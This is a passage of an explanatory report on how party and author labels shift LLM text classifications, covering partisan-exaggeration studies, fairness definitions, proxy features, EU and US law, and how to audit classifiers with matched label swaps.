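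Jeoung and colleagues took the real positions from ten questions in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey in which Democrats and Republicans place themselves on scales. On one question, 1 means the government should guarantee everyone a job and a good standard of living, and 7 means it should let people get ahead on their own. The survey also asks people to place each party on the scales, which provides human guesses of the parties' positions. Six LLMs were asked to place the parties too, and each answered 20 times.

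Jeoung and colleagues report the averages below. The medians come from their results for each question, which they list for four of the models.

| Who placed the Republicans | Average γ | Median γ |
|---|---|---|
| People in the survey | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | n/a |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | n/a |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 1.35 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 1.48 |

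On average, all six models exaggerated more than people did, and the difference is larger when comparing medians. One question, about women's rights, raised people's average considerably, with a γ of 3.26. The two parties' voters were only 0.27 points apart on that question, and because γ is calculated by dividing by this gap, a moderate error produced a large γ.

The measure covers only Republicans, but the published averages also show the estimated gaps between the parties. On the nine questions with seven-point scales, the real gap averaged 1.1 points, compared with 1.5 in people's estimates and 3.7 in GPT-3.5's. On the jobs question, GPT-3.5 placed Republicans at 6.85 and Democrats at 2.0, while their voters placed themselves at 5.11 and 3.66.

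Two features of the comparison probably make the models look worse than they are. First, the models had to place "the Republican Party", while the real figures are voters' descriptions of themselves, and a party's leaders can be further from the centre than its voters. People answered the same question about the party, so this can't easily explain why the models exaggerated more than people did. Second, the survey pools answers from several decades, ending in 2020, and the parties moved apart over that time. The human guesses come from the same years as the real positions, but a model with no date in its prompt presumably describes the parties as they are now, which might explain why the models exaggerated more.

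Five of the six models had lower figures on a second questionnaire, about moral values. The averages ranged from −0.33 for Llama 3 8B to 0.90 for Qwen2.5, so the amount of exaggeration depends a good deal on the subject.

How much people exaggerate party differences also varies more than a single average suggests. Bordalo, Tabellini and Yang (2020), in *Stereotypes and Politics*, found that American voters exaggerate these differences more on issues they consider important. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Republicans scored 3.73 out of 5 on a scale of environmental attitudes, while Democrats guessed that they would score 2.16. Democrats scored 4.15, and Republicans guessed 3.96. By the formula above, γ is about 3.7 for the Democrats' guess and −0.45 for the Republicans'. An LLM said to match human exaggeration could therefore be matching either the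 Democrats or the Republicans.

### A cure that may be an artefact

Jeoung and colleagues also tried to reduce the exaggeration. They explained this kind of thinking error to the models, asked them for reasons, or had them revise their first answers. A second measure, κ (kappa), usually fell sharply. This would be good news, since telling LLMs to ignore the party didn't help with the Austrian sentences.

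But the fall may have come from a change in the number of repeats. To calculate κ, Jeoung and colleagues first divided the number of times a model gave its most typically Republican answer for Republicans by the number of times it gave that answer for Democrats. They added one to every count to avoid dividing by zero. A model that always gives the answer for Republicans and never for Democrats therefore has a ratio of 21 with 20 repeats, but 6 with five repeats.

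On the question about liberals and conservatives, GPT-4's κ fell from 56.65 to 16.18 after the explanation, a ratio of 21 to 6, within rounding. κ fell by the same ratio on the questions about legal rights, government services and health insurance. One would expect these figures if GPT-4 had kept giving unanimous answers in fewer runs. The γ results use averages, so this problem doesn't affect them.

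### From beliefs about a party to judgments of a text

A model's exaggerated beliefs about a party don't always affect how it judges a text. GPT-3.5 had one of the two highest γ values, but adding a party label raised its truth ratings for Democrats and Republicans by almost the same amount. An exaggerated view of how the parties differ can't explain such similar increases.

More recent models still seem to identify the direction of party differences better than their size. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, asked seven LLMs how much eight Japanese and South Korean parties emphasized various issues in their manifestos. The models correctly picked which of four parties emphasized an issue most 58% of the time, compared with 22% for the best fixed guess. They placed a single party correctly on a four-level scale only 22% of the time, compared with 38% for always choosing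 the lowest level. Accuracy rose to 96% when the prompt included the true levels, so the models could use the scale but lacked the figures.

The study measured how much parties wrote about an issue, not whether they supported or opposed it. Still, a model that captures the order of the parties but not the distances between them could easily get the size of a base rate wrong while getting its direction right.

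### 1,319 names in 450 sentences

Unlike surveys of beliefs, *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025) tested judgments of text. The study put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news, such as "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict." Seven LLMs then judged whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative about the named politician. With translations into six languages, this produced nearly 25 million answers.

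The name in this experiment is the target of the sentence, so it is not an author label. A model might rate sentences about a politician more negatively without rating text differently when that politician is named as its author. But the experiment includes a very large number of names and a control with invented names, both of which most studies of author labels lack.

Elbouanani and colleagues measured inconsistency with entropy, which is zero when every name gets the same class and grows as the classes become more mixed. For one sentence, it is

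*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + *p*₃ log *p*₃)

where the *p*s are the shares of names that get each class. Using logarithms to base 2, a sentence that is positive for 90% of names and neutral for 10% has an entropy of 0.47. An even split between the three classes gives 1.58, the maximum. The inconsistency score is the average over all the sentences. It doesn't record which names did better, and a split between positive and negative counts the same as one between positive and neutral. It also includes any run-to-run variation.

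In the separate sentiment scores, the models rated sentences about left-wing and centrist politicians more positively than those about right-wing and especially far-right politicians. Larger models' biases were stronger and more alike across languages. Individual scores ran from about +0.14 for Giovanni Falcone, an Italian judge who fought the Mafia, to −0.81 for Adolf Hitler. Stalin scored −0.34, about the same as the British far-right politician Nick Griffin, so a simple preference for the left doesn't fully explain the scores.

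Names of politically similar people also had similar effects. On a scale where 1 is the most similar, Pedro Sánchez and Olaf Scholz, both social democrats, scored 0.92; Joe Biden and Kamala Harris scored 0.90; and the left-wingers Jean-Luc Mélenchon and Jeremy Corbyn scored 0.89. Random disturbance wouldn't group names by their politics, so the models must be using something they learned about these people. But the scores would be more informative alongside a typical score for two unrelated politicians, because most answers depend on the sentence rather than the name, so even two names with nothing in common would get many of the same classes.

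A test with invented names gives better evidence. Elbouanani and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent a name for each politician that fit the person's country, birth year and gender. With these names, most of the political differences disappeared, which suggests that they had come from information the models had learned about the real people. Small differences remained, with women's names scoring slightly higher than men's and Russian and other non-Western names scoring lower. "Vladimir" appears three times among the ten lowest-scoring invented names.

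These results suggest that the associations were unhelpful, because accuracy rose slightly in most cases with the invented names. But the correct answer was by definition the same for every name, so any effect of a name on an unambiguous sentence could only count as an error. Elbouanani and colleagues had also removed sentences that fitted only one person, which left little for a name to clarify. The experiment doesn't show that the associations were exaggerated, since it didn't compare them with facts about the politicians.

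### Is context part of the meaning?

Elbouanani and colleagues hold that an unbiased classifier would give the same answer whichever name is in the sentence. Vallejo Vera and Driggers are more sympathetic to the use of names, describing party names as context that both people and LLMs use to interpret a statement, though they also call the result a bias.

One argument for including context is that some sentences are incomplete without it. The words alone don't show whether expanding the fast-track procedure would help refugees, and reclaimed slurs are an even clearer example. Hiding the party doesn't remove assumptions either, because the reader falls back on a default, which was neutral for people and negative for LLMs.

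The argument against using the label is that a group's average doesn't show whether a particular member is typical. A classifier that relies on a party's reputation will tend to misclassify sentences that depart from the party's usual position, such as the FPÖ sentence in favour of integration, even if its base rate for the party is accurate.

Using the party's name can also hide changes in its position. Suppose 20% of a party's vague sentences about immigration used to be positive, and in a new manifesto 50% are. A classifier that relies on the old rate might call all of them negative, and a researcher would conclude that the party had hardened its position when it had softened it. Political scientists classify manifestos to measure where parties stand, so they have a good reason to hide the name even if it improves the classifier's guess about each sentence.

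The two sides disagree less once it is clear whom the label describes. A manifesto's author is the party, so knowing how the FPÖ uses a word means knowing something about the author, much like knowing that a friend is often sarcastic. "A person from China" could be any of more than a billion people, so a reader learns almost nothing from that label about how one of them uses words.

The classifier's task also matters. Context can help settle what a sentence means, but it is much less relevant to whether an essay is well written or whether a claim, such as the statement on Taiwan's sovereignty, is sound.

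### A test with the real authors

Researchers could use the Austrian sentences to distinguish the four explanations, because the sentences' real authors are known. Experts would decide what each sentence meant. A classifier would then judge it with no party name, the true party's name, and each of the false ones. If the names carry information, the true name should bring the classifier's answers closer to the experts' than a false name does.

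That comparison alone isn't enough, since a true base rate would also pass it. The answers also need to be split by whether the sentence is typical of its party. In an invented example, one party has 200 sentences, of which 140 are negative (typical) and 60 are positive (atypical). Half of each kind are clearly worded and half are vague. With no name shown, the classifier correctly classifies 90% of the clear sentences and 60% of the vague ones.

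| What the true party's name does | Typical, right | Atypical, right | All, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No name given | 105 | 45 | 150 |
| Clarifies the vague sentences | 126 | 54 | 180 |
| Adds the true base rate (70% negative) | 133 | 27 | 160 |
| Adds an exaggerated one (95% negative) | 140 | 0 | 140 |
| Disturbs some answers at random | 98 | 42 | 140 |

If the label clarifies the words, the classifier gets better at judging both typical and atypical sentences. If the classifier uses the label as a true base rate, the label outweighs vague wording but not clear wording, so the classifier gets 28 more typical sentences right and 18 more atypical ones wrong. If it exaggerates the base rate, the label outweighs all wording, and the classifier stops responding to the words. If the label disturbs the classifier at random, the total number of errors is the same as with exaggeration, but the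 errors fall on both kinds of sentence, and a false name would do as much harm as the true one.

The expert reading would be the hard part because, as Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer found, party names sway people too. Experts who knew the party might apply the same expectation, and the true name would then look informative when it wasn't. The experts should work from the rest of the manifesto with the names removed, and set aside any sentence whose meaning the surrounding text doesn't make clear. The 200 sentences would also be too few, since they come from four parties and each may have only a few atypical ones.

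### What the cases support

Nobody seems to have run this test, so the existing experiments support some explanations better than others without settling the matter:

| Case | Best-supported explanation | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians' messages, "partisan" | clarification | weak: one published flip, which a base rate could also produce |
| Truth ratings, speaker's party | disturbance | moderate, and mainly for GPT-3.5 |
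| Manifesto sentences, party name | a base rate, true or exaggerated | strong that expectations about the party matter, none on whether they are exaggerated |
| Political statements, nationality | an exaggerated base rate | fairly strong on Taiwan, weak on pandemic policy |
| Hate speech, stated ethnicity | disturbance from reported speech | moderate, though Llama 3 8B also reacted to the ethnicity itself |
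| Hate speech, reclaimed slurs | clarification | strong for human readers, weak for LLMs |
| Grading, name in the file | disturbance | fairly strong: the effect changed with the document and the delivery route |
| Grading, famous author or university | a base rate, true or exaggerated | moderate |

For the manifesto sentences, the share of "positive" answers differed by 30 percentage points between the Green and FPÖ versions. That difference could reflect a stereotype or accurate information, since the two parties do disagree about immigration. If 90% of the Greens' sentences and 10% of the FPÖ's were positive, a classifier using those accurate base rates could shift its answers that much. The labels had no effect on less divisive subjects, but that would be expected whether the classifier's expectations about the parties were accurate or exaggerated.

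On Taiwan, the evidence for exaggeration is better because DeepSeek Reasoner's stated reason did not allow for Chinese people who disagree with Beijing. Even there, nobody has compared the change in score with a survey of Chinese opinion. Exaggeration has been measured only in studies where LLMs described groups or answered on their behalf, so its role in classifying texts is an inference. Attia and Chudziak's last step suggests testing this directly by putting the true base rates in the prompt along with the label. If the model had been relying on exaggerated rates, the label's effect should shrink.

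## What different standards of fairness say about a flip

Even an accurate base rate may be unfair to use. Suppose 200 political messages all read "We all know what he did for this town", which can be praise or an accusation. Party A's members sent 100 of them and party B's members sent the other 100. Sixty of A's messages and 40 of B's are attacks, and the rest are harmless.

A classifier that uses the party label and these base rates flags all of A's messages as attacks and none of B's. It gets 120 of the 200 messages right, which are A's 60 attacks and B's 60 harmless messages. A blind classifier receives the same input 200 times, so it has to give the same answer every time, and it gets 100 right whether it flags everything or nothing.

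Using the party therefore raises accuracy from 50% to 60%. But the party classifier wrongly flags all 40 of A's harmless messages and none of B's 60. The main standards of fairness give different answers on whether that is unfair.

### The same words under two labels

The simplest standard requires withholding the label. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) calls this "fairness through unawareness" and counts a program as fair as long as it doesn't explicitly use the protected attribute, which here is the party. The blind classifier meets this standard and the party classifier doesn't. Without the label, the two members of a matched pair are the same input, so any flip between them is run-to-run variation.

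*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) proposed a standard based on a program's answers instead of its inputs. A program shows causal discrimination if changing one attribute, and nothing else, changes the answer. The score is the share of inputs for which this happens. With two labels, that is the flip rate, which is 100% for the party classifier and 0% for the blind one. With more than two labels, an input counts if switching between any two of them changes the answer, so the score can be higher than the flip rate for any single pair.

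They contrast this with group discrimination, the difference between groups in the share that gets a given answer. If every text appears once under each label, group discrimination is the size of the net shift, and they prove that it can't exceed the causal score. It can also be zero when a program treats two groups differently. In their example, a bank's program lends to a random 30% of purple applicants and to the 30% of green applicants with the most savings.

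Galhotra and colleagues use "discrimination" as a neutral word, noting that a program for recognising cats should discriminate between cats and dogs, so somebody still has to decide which attributes should not matter. They also allow testers to score only the inputs that a program will receive in practice. For author labels, that would exclude pairs in which one version is implausible, such as a demand to abolish Turkish citizens' special rights attributed to the Austrian Greens.

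Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, developed a version for words inside a text. Their starting point was a classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. If *f*(*x*) is the score for a text and *f*(*x*′) is the score after swapping the identity word, a fair classifier must satisfy

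|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ ε

for every text and every swap, where ε is the largest difference the tester will accept. The same test works for author labels. Because it compares scores, it can detect an effect that is too small to change the class. But it can also pass a classifier that flips. If the party classifier's scores are the base rates, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, the difference is 0.2. With ε at 0.25, the classifier would pass even though every pair flips.

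Garg and colleagues think the two comments in a pair should sometimes get different answers. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult, unlike "That's so straight", so treating them alike could harm the more vulnerable group. They concentrate on harmless comments, where they expect fewer such exceptions. Reclaimed slurs are the equivalent exception for author labels.

The consequences of ignoring a swap also depend on how the data arose. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) distinguishes data in which the class causes the text, as when a politician decides to attack and then chooses the words, from data in which the text causes the class, as when a grader reads the words and then chooses the mark. The two cases need different training methods, and a classifier that ignores the swap has different guarantees in each case about how well it will work on new data.

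### Error rates and calibrated scores

Other standards compare how well a classifier serves each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal error rates, which they call equalized odds. For the political messages, this means two equalities:

P(flag | attack, party A) = P(flag | attack, party B)

P(flag | harmless, party A) = P(flag | harmless, party B)

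The party classifier fails both standards as badly as possible, with 100% for A and 0% for B on each. The blind classifier meets both, but only because it makes no distinctions.

Whether GPT-3.5's truth ratings look biased by party depends on the measure used. When the prompt named the speaker's party, the model's accuracy fell much further for Republicans than for Democrats, but its error rates were similar for both.

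Testing for equal error rates requires a record of the right answers, which isn't needed to compare matched pairs. The test also can't establish what caused a difference. Hardt and colleagues prove that two situations can produce identical statistics and still differ in what most people would consider fair.

Calibration requires that, within each party, about 60% of the messages given a 60% probability of being attacks are attacks, and likewise for other scores. The party classifier meets this standard if it gives A's messages 60% and B's 40%. A blind classifier that gives every message 50% is correct for the 200 messages together, but its score is too low for A's messages and too high for B's.

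No classifier could meet both standards here. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove that a classifier can be calibrated within groups and have balanced errors only if the groups have the same base rate or it predicts perfectly. They define errors as balanced when harmless messages have the same average score in both parties, and attacks do too.

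The conflict follows from a little algebra. Let *x* be the average score of harmless messages, *y* the average score of attacks and *μ* a party's share of attacks. Calibration makes the average score of all the party's messages equal to *μ*, so

(1 − *μ*)*x* + *μy* = *μ*, which gives *x* = (1 − *y*) × *μ* ÷ (1 − *μ*)

For party A, *μ* is 0.6 and *x* = 1.5 × (1 − *y*). For party B, *μ* is 0.4 and *x* = 0.67 × (1 − *y*). If *x* and *y* are the same for both parties, both equations hold only when *y* = 1 and *x* = 0. That would be perfect prediction, which is impossible when the wording is identical.

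| Standard | Party classifier | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Label withheld | fails | meets |
| No causal discrimination | fails: every pair flips | meets |
| Score difference of at most ε | fails if ε is below 0.2 | meets |
| Equal error rates | fails | meets |
| Calibration within each party | meets, with scores of 60% and 40% | fails, with 50% for all |

If the party classifier relied on exaggerated base rates, such as 90% and 10%, it would fail calibration too.

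Whether the blind classifier is the better choice depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to know how many attacks each party sends can add up the calibrated scores and get the correct totals, 60 and 40. Adding up the blind scores gives 50 and 50, and counting the party classifier's flags is even less accurate, at 100 and 0. But if a moderator removed the flagged messages, A's 40 harmless authors would lose theirs because of what other members of their party wrote. The pair-based standards and equal error rates describe that harm better than calibration does.

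A more accurate classifier would ease the conflict. Hardt and colleagues argue that their standard gives whoever runs the classifier a reason to collect better evidence, since a perfect classifier has equal error rates. The post each message replied to might show whether the message was praise or an accusation, and the party would then matter much less.

### If the author had belonged to the other party

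Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed as their own standard, is about a person rather than an input. A decision is fair to an author if it would have been the same had that author belonged to another group. Things that group membership doesn't affect stay fixed, while things it does affect, possibly including the text, change with it. Working this out takes three steps:

1. Infer the author's hidden traits from the actual text and group.
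2. Change the group.
3. Work out what the author would then have written, and classify that.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that members of party A write more bluntly than members of party B who are just as hostile:

- party A: bluntness = hostility + 2
- party B: bluntness = hostility

A message is an attack if its author's hostility is at least 4. A member of party A writes a message with a bluntness of 5, so the author's hostility is 3 and the message is harmless. If the same person had been a member of party B, they would have written a message with a bluntness of 3.

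| Classifier | Actual message, from A | What the author would have written in B | Actual message, relabelled B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind: flags bluntness of 4 or more | flagged (5) | not flagged (3) | flagged (5) |
| Sees the party and subtracts 2 for A | not flagged (3) | not flagged (3) | flagged (5) |

The blind classifier never flips on a matched pair, but it is counterfactually unfair because it flags this author only for having picked up party A's style. The classifier that sees the party is counterfactually fair even though it flips when the label changes, so a flip can result from correcting an unfairness.

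Kusner and colleagues make the same point with car insurance. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices using car colour but not race overcharges that group. Adding race to the calculation removes the overcharge.

Swapping a label is a narrower test than counterfactual fairness. It keeps the text fixed and measures how the classifier responds to the label, which anyone with access to the classifier can do. Testing counterfactual fairness also requires an account of how group membership shapes what people write. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) compare the two approaches on tables of personal data in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*. In one set of comparisons, they change only the sensitive attribute,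 which they say "ignores causal propagation". In the other, an LLM proposes which of the person's other details would have changed too.

People who test LLMs often use "counterfactual fairness" for the plain swap, which can be confusing. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, requires the same output for inputs that are identical except for the attribute, which is much closer to what Galhotra and colleagues defined. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, object that a realistic counterfactual would change more than writing style or anything else visible in the text.

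A recent experiment gives an idea of what a swap can miss. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 5,376 human debates as conversations with LLMs. After adjustment for other differences, the models were 7.6 percentage points more likely to accept an argument from a left-wing debater than from a right-wing one. The gap was 13.6 points in a controlled version where simulated debaters defended the same position for different reasons. For example, a left-wing debater might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing one because it extends the state's power.

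These aren't matched pairs, because the wording differs. A model could have a flip rate of zero and still favour the left-wing debaters in this way. But the gap doesn't show that the debaters' politics affected the models' judgments, since the models may have rated some reasons as more persuasive regardless of who gave them. Elbouanani and colleagues acknowledge that their adjustments to the real debates can't recreate the same argument coming from an otherwise identical person with different politics.

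Counterfactual fairness is especially hard to apply to party membership. If people join a party because of their opinions, changing the party wouldn't change their opinions, and the author might write the same message, which makes the standard equivalent to the plain swap. But if membership shapes opinions, the author would have written something else. Both are probably true to some extent, and the 200 messages can't settle the question. If party had no effect on the wording, the blind classifier would be counterfactually fair and the party classifier wouldn't, but a different assumption could reverse that.

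This dependence on assumptions is a general difficulty. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, explains that different causal accounts can fit the same data but lead to different conclusions about which classifiers are fair. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that anyone using counterfactuals must first choose which imaginary worlds to consider and how to judge how close they are to the real one.

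*What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) raises the deeper objection that social relations and meanings make up a category like sex, so it isn't a separate cause that one can switch while everything else keeps its meaning. The objection has less force for party affiliation, because people do change parties, though someone who leaves the Greens for the FPÖ has usually changed in other ways too. Garg and colleagues avoid the problem by swapping words rather than people's identities, and a label swap does the same.

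### What remains after the label is removed

Withholding the label guarantees that the classifier treats identical texts identically, but the party can still influence its judgment because other parts of a text can act as proxies for the party.

Suppose a party hashtag appears in 80 of party A's 100 messages, at the same rate in attacks and harmless messages, and in none of B's. A classifier that isn't given the author's party can learn that 60% of messages with the hashtag are attacks, compared with 43% of the rest. It then flags the 80 messages with the hashtag and classifies 58% of all 200 messages correctly, nearly as many as the party classifier. It wrongly flags 32 of A's 40 harmless messages and none of B's, but its flip rate is still zero because it has no author label to swap.

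Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test for such proxies. Sharma works for Upstart, a lending company, and wrote the test for lending data, but it can also be applied to words. It looks for the single value of a feature that most strongly suggests membership of a group, using the rule

odds of membership given the feature = Bayes factor × odds of membership beforehand

The Bayes factor is how many times more common the feature is among members than among others. If a phrase appears in 1% of party A's messages and 0.1% of party B's, the factor is 10. With equal numbers of messages from each party, anyone who sees the phrase can be 91% sure the author belongs to A. The phrase is so rare that it would barely change a measure averaged over all messages, so Sharma looks for the most revealing value.

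Group size matters too. A rule that counts a feature as a proxy only if it makes membership 95% certain requires a Bayes factor of 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but about 614 for one that makes up 3%. Such a rule would miss many words that point to a small party, so Sharma sets the same Bayes factor for every group.

LLMs don't need a hashtag. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, had GPT-4o and a small Llama model guess whether people were Republicans or Democrats from their posts on Debate.org and Reddit. The table shows GPT-4o's F1 scores on topics other than politics, where guessing at random would score 0.5:

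| Posts on non-political topics | One text | All of a person's texts |
|---|---|---|
| Debate.org | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Reddit | 0.61 | 0.80 |

The right-hand column is based on the texts from each person that the model was most confident about. Texts about religion, economics and health revealed more about a person's party than texts about sport, music or fashion. One party used some of the revealing words more than the other did, such as "Taylor Swift" in discussions of music. Other words, like "abortion", were about equally common in both parties' texts, so the model must also have used the way people wrote about the subject.

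The left-hand column shows roughly what to expect from a classifier that reads one message at a time, with guesses only modestly better than chance. If the platform also supplies an account's history, the right-hand column is a closer match. The Reddit figures may be too high for ordinary users, because Lee and colleagues chose people whose comments were well received in strongly partisan forums. But both models are from 2024, and newer ones may guess more accurately.

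A model can infer a person's group without using it to judge them. In *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026), nine LLMs identified the intended ethnic or cultural group of résumés without names about 76% of the time, but their scores differed very little between groups. When the models had to pick the better of two résumés, one group seemed to fare far worse, but most models nearly always called it a tie once ties were allowed. An inferred group can still affect other kinds of output. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), a small qualitative study, found that ChatGPT's answers matched political views it had inferred from a user's remarks, though this concerns the person asking rather than a text's author.

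Removing every clue isn't realistic. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Alice, who finds a trip to South America easy because she was raised in Portugal. Replacing "Portugal" with "a country" hides her origin, but it also hides why the trip was easy, presumably because she went to Brazil and spoke the language. The problem is worse with political messages, because the opinions that reveal the author's party are often what the classifier has to read.

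### Political opinion in EU law

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data that reveals a person's political opinions, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, research with suitable safeguards, and information that the person has clearly made public. That last exception would normally cover a member of parliament's party. The name of a party on its own manifesto isn't personal data, because the GDPR protects people, not organisations.

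Inferred political views can be covered too. In a 2022 case about officials' declarations of interests (C-184/20), the EU's Court of Justice held that data counts as sensitive if one can deduce sensitive information from it. So Article 9 may apply to a platform that guesses users' parties from their posts, even if it never asks for them. Article 22 also limits fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Such decisions may not rely on sensitive data without explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both cases require safeguards.

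Protection against discrimination is less complete. Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination based on "political or any other opinion", but the Charter is addressed to EU institutions and to member states when they implement EU law. The EU directive on equal treatment at work covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. In 2021 the Court of Justice distinguished "religion or belief" from political opinion (C-804/18 and C-341/19). An employee who is treated worse because of a party label therefore usually has to rely on national law.

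For platforms, the main law is the Digital Services Act. Article 14 requires them to apply their rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for freedom of expression. It doesn't mention party labels, but a platform would struggle to call a classifier objective if it removed a post under one party's name and kept the same words under another's. Article 17 requires platforms to tell users why their posts were removed, including whether automated tools played a part. Article 20 gives users of all but the smallest platforms a right to complain, and platforms may not let software alone decide the complaint. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess every year the risks their systems pose to non-discrimination, public debate and elections.

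### Party affiliation in the United States

In the United States, legal protection against political discrimination depends on who makes the decision and where. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on discrimination at work, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, but not political party. Federal civil service law, however, calls for fair treatment of government employees and applicants regardless of political affiliation.

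Local laws on political discrimination vary, so a CV classifier with a given flip rate for party could be lawful in one place and unlawful in another. The District of Columbia's Human Rights Act lists political affiliation alongside race and sex, and applies to jobs, housing and public services. California's Labor Code stops employers from controlling their employees' political activities or affiliations. New York protects certain political activities outside working hours, such as campaigning and fundraising, which isn't the same as protecting party membership.

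The First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies, and it protects platforms' own choices about what to publish. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance. It sent the cases over Texas and Florida's moderation laws back to the lower courts without a final ruling on either law. The decision does not require platforms to treat the political parties alike.

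Executive Order 14319, from July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The neutrality principle prohibits developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing rules by March 2026.

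Neither document sets a maximum flip rate. The word "intentionally" also leaves a gap, because a model may have learned from its training text to classify the same sentence differently under two parties' names, without any developer intending it.

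## How to audit a classifier that sees author labels

The auditor submits the same texts under different author labels and counts how often the classifier's judgment changes. Neither the law nor fairness standards set a limit on these changes, so the auditor has to decide how many are acceptable for a particular classifier and use. The count means little unless the auditor also knows which labels reach the model and how often its judgments change when the label stays the same.

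### Tracing the labels

A label most obviously reaches a classifier through the prompt, but a name can also appear in a filename, the author field of a Word or PDF file, an email signature, a username or a web address. Some platforms' software may add an account's history to the prompt. A classifier trained for the job may also have learned from labels that its current users don't know about.

The auditor should list all these routes and then check what reaches the model, because software between the user and the model can add or remove information. The service that Popov used removes the names of uploaded files. An auditor who tested it by renaming uploads would have found no effect, but only because the models never received the names. The best check is a log of the exact text that the model receives. Without a log, the auditor can put a different invented name in each field and ask the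 model to list everything in its input about the author. Any name in the answer has reached the model, but a name missing from the answer may have reached it too.

Next, the auditor writes down whether each label should be allowed to affect the class, why, and in which direction. The speaker's group can reasonably affect whether a slur counts as abuse, but an author's name shouldn't affect the mark a piece of writing gets. Whether a party's name should affect the class of a manifesto sentence depends on whether the researcher wants the sentence's most likely meaning or wants to know if the party has changed its position.

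It is best to record predictions before running anything, because almost any flip can look reasonable to someone who already knows the result. Popov publicly registered predictions in advance, including that each model would score a document higher when the filename contained its own family's name than when it contained a rival's. In the first experiment, only Gemini did so, by 0.05 points.

The labels should differ in one respect at a time. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues varied the institution on machine-learning papers, they paired MIT with American names and Midlands State University, in Zimbabwe, with Zimbabwean names. This makes each author believable, but either the university or the name could then cause a different verdict.

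### Choosing the texts

An audit should use real texts of the kind the classifier will receive, and every label should be plausible on them. Automatic methods can get this wrong. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to generate attributes that might sway another LLM's decisions on job, loan and university applications, and to write the matching versions of each application. One loan application combined the name Miguel Garcia with a Hindu religious affiliation, which is possible but unusual.

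A random sample may contain few borderline texts, where most flips are likely to occur. The auditor can find more by selecting texts with probabilities near the cut-off, or by running the classifier several times without author labels and selecting texts whose class changes between runs. The sample should still include clear cases, since a label can sometimes reverse a confident classification.

Adding close calls to the sample raises its flip rate above the rate in ordinary use, so the auditor has to weight the results. Suppose 10% of a platform's posts are close calls and 20% of those flip, while 1% of the clear posts flip. A sample with equal numbers of each has a flip rate of 10.5%, but the rate on the platform would be 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%.

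The auditor also needs to know whether the classifier can do its job, since one that answers "not hateful" to everything will never change its answer when the label changes. Chae and colleagues checked how their ten models used a seven-point scale before comparing any labels. Two models, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. With these two included, the models appeared to favour their own selections by 0.18 points even in the blind condition, but the difference was 0.003 without them. In Alharbi's study, where author identity had almost no effect, the models also missed errors in the papers and described figures they hadn't received.

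### Running the conditions

Each text should go through the classifier in four ways:

| Input | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The text with no label (blind condition) | shows which label moved the answer, and in which direction |
| The text with a neutral attribution, such as "A person said" | separates the effect of a particular label from that of any attribution |
| The text with each author label | gives the matched pairs |
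| An exact repeat of each of these inputs | measures run-to-run variation |

The hate-speech experiment with stated ethnicities lacked a neutral attribution as a control. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), LLMs scored answers to questions on a scale from 1 to 10, sometimes with a note about who had provided the answer. On Llama 3.1 8B, a note that the author belonged to a negatively perceived group, such as extremists, lowered the average score by 0.94, but a note about a positively perceived group also lowered it, by about 0.19. Some of the larger drop may therefore be a reaction to any note about the author, and a neutral note is needed to measure how much.

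The order of the inputs should be random. If all the label A runs came first and the provider changed its system halfway through, the change would look like an effect of the label.

For a classifier that gives scores, a trial run can show how many repeats are necessary. Popov's calculation for comparing two names amounts to

gradings per name = 2 × σ² × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ Δ²

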